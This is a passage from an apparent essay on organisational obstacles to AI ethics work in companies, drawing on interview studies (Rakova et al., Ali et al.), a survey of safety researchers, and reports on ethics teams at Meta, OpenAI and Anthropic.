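The projects in Munich were research consortia, which seldom have a product to launch next month. Three interview studies describe what happens in companies.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They excluded pure researchers and chose people whose work on responsible AI directly affected products. Fourteen of the 26 did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs.

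Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. (The lead author is not the Ali who led the audit of Facebook's advertisements.) The researchers call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had little formal authority and had to persuade their colleagues to work differently.

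*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) used interviews and workshops with people in a range of roles and companies. It focuses on how participants got colleagues from other professions to work on fairness at all.

### Authority to delay a launch

Engineers were rarely hostile to the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. One worker said that everybody was happy to help. But when a recommendation would have taken too much time or delayed a launch, the workers could not insist on it, because leaders had given them neither the authority nor the resources. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. An auditor whose clients followed nine recommendations out of ten would still count among the 80%, so the figure may make the problem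 sound worse than it is.

Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of legal trouble. Some employees used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to go into use.

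Rakova and colleagues also presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary company with the same problems. One recommendation from the workshop was to let people at several levels of an organisation veto a product. A veto could help even if nobody used it, because a product manager who knows that an ethicist can stop a launch has a reason to consult the ethicist early.

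But authority is of little use without time. Suppose the companion chatbot company releases a new version every two weeks, and interviewing teenagers about a change takes ten weeks. The company will have released five versions before it knows what the teenagers think. It could wait for the interviews before releasing major changes and rely on its 200 test conversations for minor ones, but someone would need the authority to decide which changes are major.

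### Incentives and translation

People who launch products can usually show what they achieved. A new feature might raise use of the chatbot by 2%, whereas an ethicist who persuades the company to drop a harmful feature can point only to harm that didn't happen. Ali and colleagues found that workers struggled to demonstrate results in companies that rewarded employees for meeting numerical targets. Volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues had trouble fitting their ethics work into performance reviews. Some participants thought a misleading measure was a bigger threat than having none.

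Ali and colleagues connect these problems to what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's official policy and what it does or achieves. In one kind of decoupling, staff ignore the policy. In the other, they follow it but it has little effect on the outcome. A chatbot company could complete an ethics review before every release, as it promised, and still fail the check because it never found out whether users in crisis reached a counsellor.

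Different professions also describe the same work differently. Rakova and colleagues noticed that project managers talked about product life cycles and industry trends, while lawyers talked about governance guidelines. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* found that someone often had to do "bridging" work to help colleagues understand one another, and that companies seldom recognised this work. The SynBERC dispute over the handbook suggests what can happen when nobody does it or each side expects the other to.

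The same study found that practitioners often "piggybacked" on projects their company already supported. For example, an ethicist might add questions about teenagers' disclosures to an existing privacy review. This is a sensible way to work without a budget, but it favours harms similar to those the company already manages. A leaked conversation fits easily into a privacy review, but there is no obvious place in one to consider a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends.

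Frequent reorganisations undo some of this effort. Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations cut ethics workers off from colleagues they had won over and from knowledge of how a product worked. This is a particular problem for feedback on repairs. If measuring a repair's effect takes six months, the team that asked for the measurement may no longer exist when the result arrives.

### The risk of speaking up

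An ethics worker without formal authority may have to object in person, often to someone with influence over the worker's career. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised concerns took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. So the people most likely to recognise some harms from experience may also have the most to lose by reporting them.

The way the studies were done supports this finding. Only 11 of the interviews by Rakova and colleagues were recorded, and some participants asked to check the notes to protect their anonymity. Several participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by the time the researchers submitted their paper a year later. Many people declined to talk to Ali and colleagues, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

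A company could reduce the risk by letting staff report concerns to someone outside the product's chain of command and by recording how it responds. This would also give its ethicists a little more independence, although the company would still choose whom to hire.

### Why researchers avoid studying people

Even a well-protected ethicist needs evidence about users, which takes time and money to collect. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from every discipline valued studies of people more than they practised them. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, with an average of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8.

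One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost the grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. These figures come from only two people and may not be typical, but they suggest that one large human study costs as much as about 300 computational papers. This gives researchers whose careers depend on publishing a reason to choose computational work.

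Technical researchers favoured research with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. They were often unfamiliar with interviews as a research method, and one suspected that interview evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. Some supervisors discouraged research with human participants, and one doctoral student was quietly fitting it into a project that looked like ordinary AI research.

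Yet some technical researchers saw the problem. One said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that their own work had assumed someone else had already defined it. An embedded ethicist could help such a researcher a great deal.

Adding an interview study to every project would not be enough, however. *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers include people in a poorly designed study to make their work look valid. For example, a chatbot company that hurriedly interviewed ten of its employees' teenage children could say it had consulted young people, but it would learn little about users in crisis.

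The survey probably understates technical researchers' resistance, because most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose attendees have already chosen to mix with other fields. Since 71% of participants worked in academia, the survey is more reliable about what limits research on safety and ethics than about what happens inside the largest AI companies.

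### A dedicated ethicist or shared responsibility

Companies have to decide whether to employ ethics specialists or make ethics part of everyone's job. A separate team has its own expertise and can disagree with product teams, but those teams may ignore it. If engineers share the responsibility, they can act on a concern immediately, but each may assume somebody else is dealing with it. One person told Rakova and colleagues that new issues raised the question "Whose job is this?"

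Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. According to press reports, most of its members moved to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, where Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI. Working closer to the products could have given them more influence on design, or left them with managers whose main goal was to ship those products. The move alone doesn't show which happened, and nobody has published a count of how often their advice changed a product before and after it.

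Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, joined OpenAI in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics and left in July 2026. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, her work covered ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her.

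OpenAI replied that no single person or team owns ethics and that several research teams build it into their models. Bakalar had similarly argued at a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its "moral centre", though her own job was to lead the work. It is consistent to believe that every engineer should think about ethics and that somebody should be responsible for noticing when they don't.

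OpenAI's work with clinicians on mental health supports its reply in part, because it shows that research teams there can use outsiders' knowledge of a harm to change a model. But its more general claim that ethics is "deeply embedded" is hard to check unless the company says which team handles a new harm and who can delay a release because of it.

OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted its aim of benefiting all humanity, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, as reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. But in July 2026 it reorganised to bring safety and research teams closer together, saying that safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models and launches (Free Press Journal, 2026). If safety work gained that role, the reorganisation addressed the lack of authority that ethics workers elsewhere complained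 about.

Several senior people also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Bakalar with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures may not all have been protests. The Free Press Journal ties Heidecke's to the reorganisation rather than to any stated disagreement over safety, and Bakalar declined to comment on hers. Still, losing so many people in a short time has much the same practical effect as the reorganisations Ali and colleagues describe, because those who stay lose contacts and knowledge.

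Anthropic gives philosophers a more direct part in engineering. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists, was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote parts of it. Because Anthropic uses the document in training, a change to a paragraph about honesty can affect how the model answers. Engineers therefore already use what these philosophers write, whereas an ethicist who writes recommendations for a product team depends on someone else to act on them.

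Working inside an engineering organisation makes it much easier for ethicists to get their work used, but it doesn't guarantee the other steps needed to connect the study of harms to their mitigation. Philosophers can explain why a chatbot should respect a user's independence without knowing which users have come to depend on it. They would need evidence from those users to know whether a paragraph of the model's constitution had helped, and writing the constitution does not in itself give them authority over the model's release.

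### How far the accounts can be generalised

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the events they describe. The embedded researchers in Delft and Munich evaluated arrangements they had helped to run, which may have made the arrangements look more successful than they were. Much of the SynBERC account comes from people who resigned or from managers defending the centre.

The interview studies are less personal, but they depend on who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, or at most one in six. Suppose that, out of 100 ethics workers, 60 have companies that usually follow their advice and 40 have companies that usually ignore it. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second agree to an interview, 12 of the 18 interviewees will report being ignored. That is two-thirds of the sample, compared with 40% of all the workers. Non-disclosure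 agreements could bias the sample the other way by silencing the people with the worst experiences.

The interviews are therefore better evidence of how ethics work fails than of how often it does. The same obstacles came up in studies with different samples, so they are probably common. But 21 of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were in the United States, and Rakova's and Ali's teams both finished their interviews before chatbots became most AI companies' main product. A small laboratory that trains one large model may work quite differently from a corporation with hundreds of products.

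Companies could provide better evidence without revealing confidential conversations by logging each recommendation from an ethicist, whether the team adopted it, whether it delayed a release, and any effects measured later. If a company received 60 recommendations in a year, adopted 45 and measured the effects of five, outsiders would learn that its main weakness was in checking whether the recommendations worked. A company with several similar product teams could also place ethicists in a randomly chosen half of them and compare the logs after a year. The teams without an ethicist would need another way to record concerns, or they would appear to have no problems.
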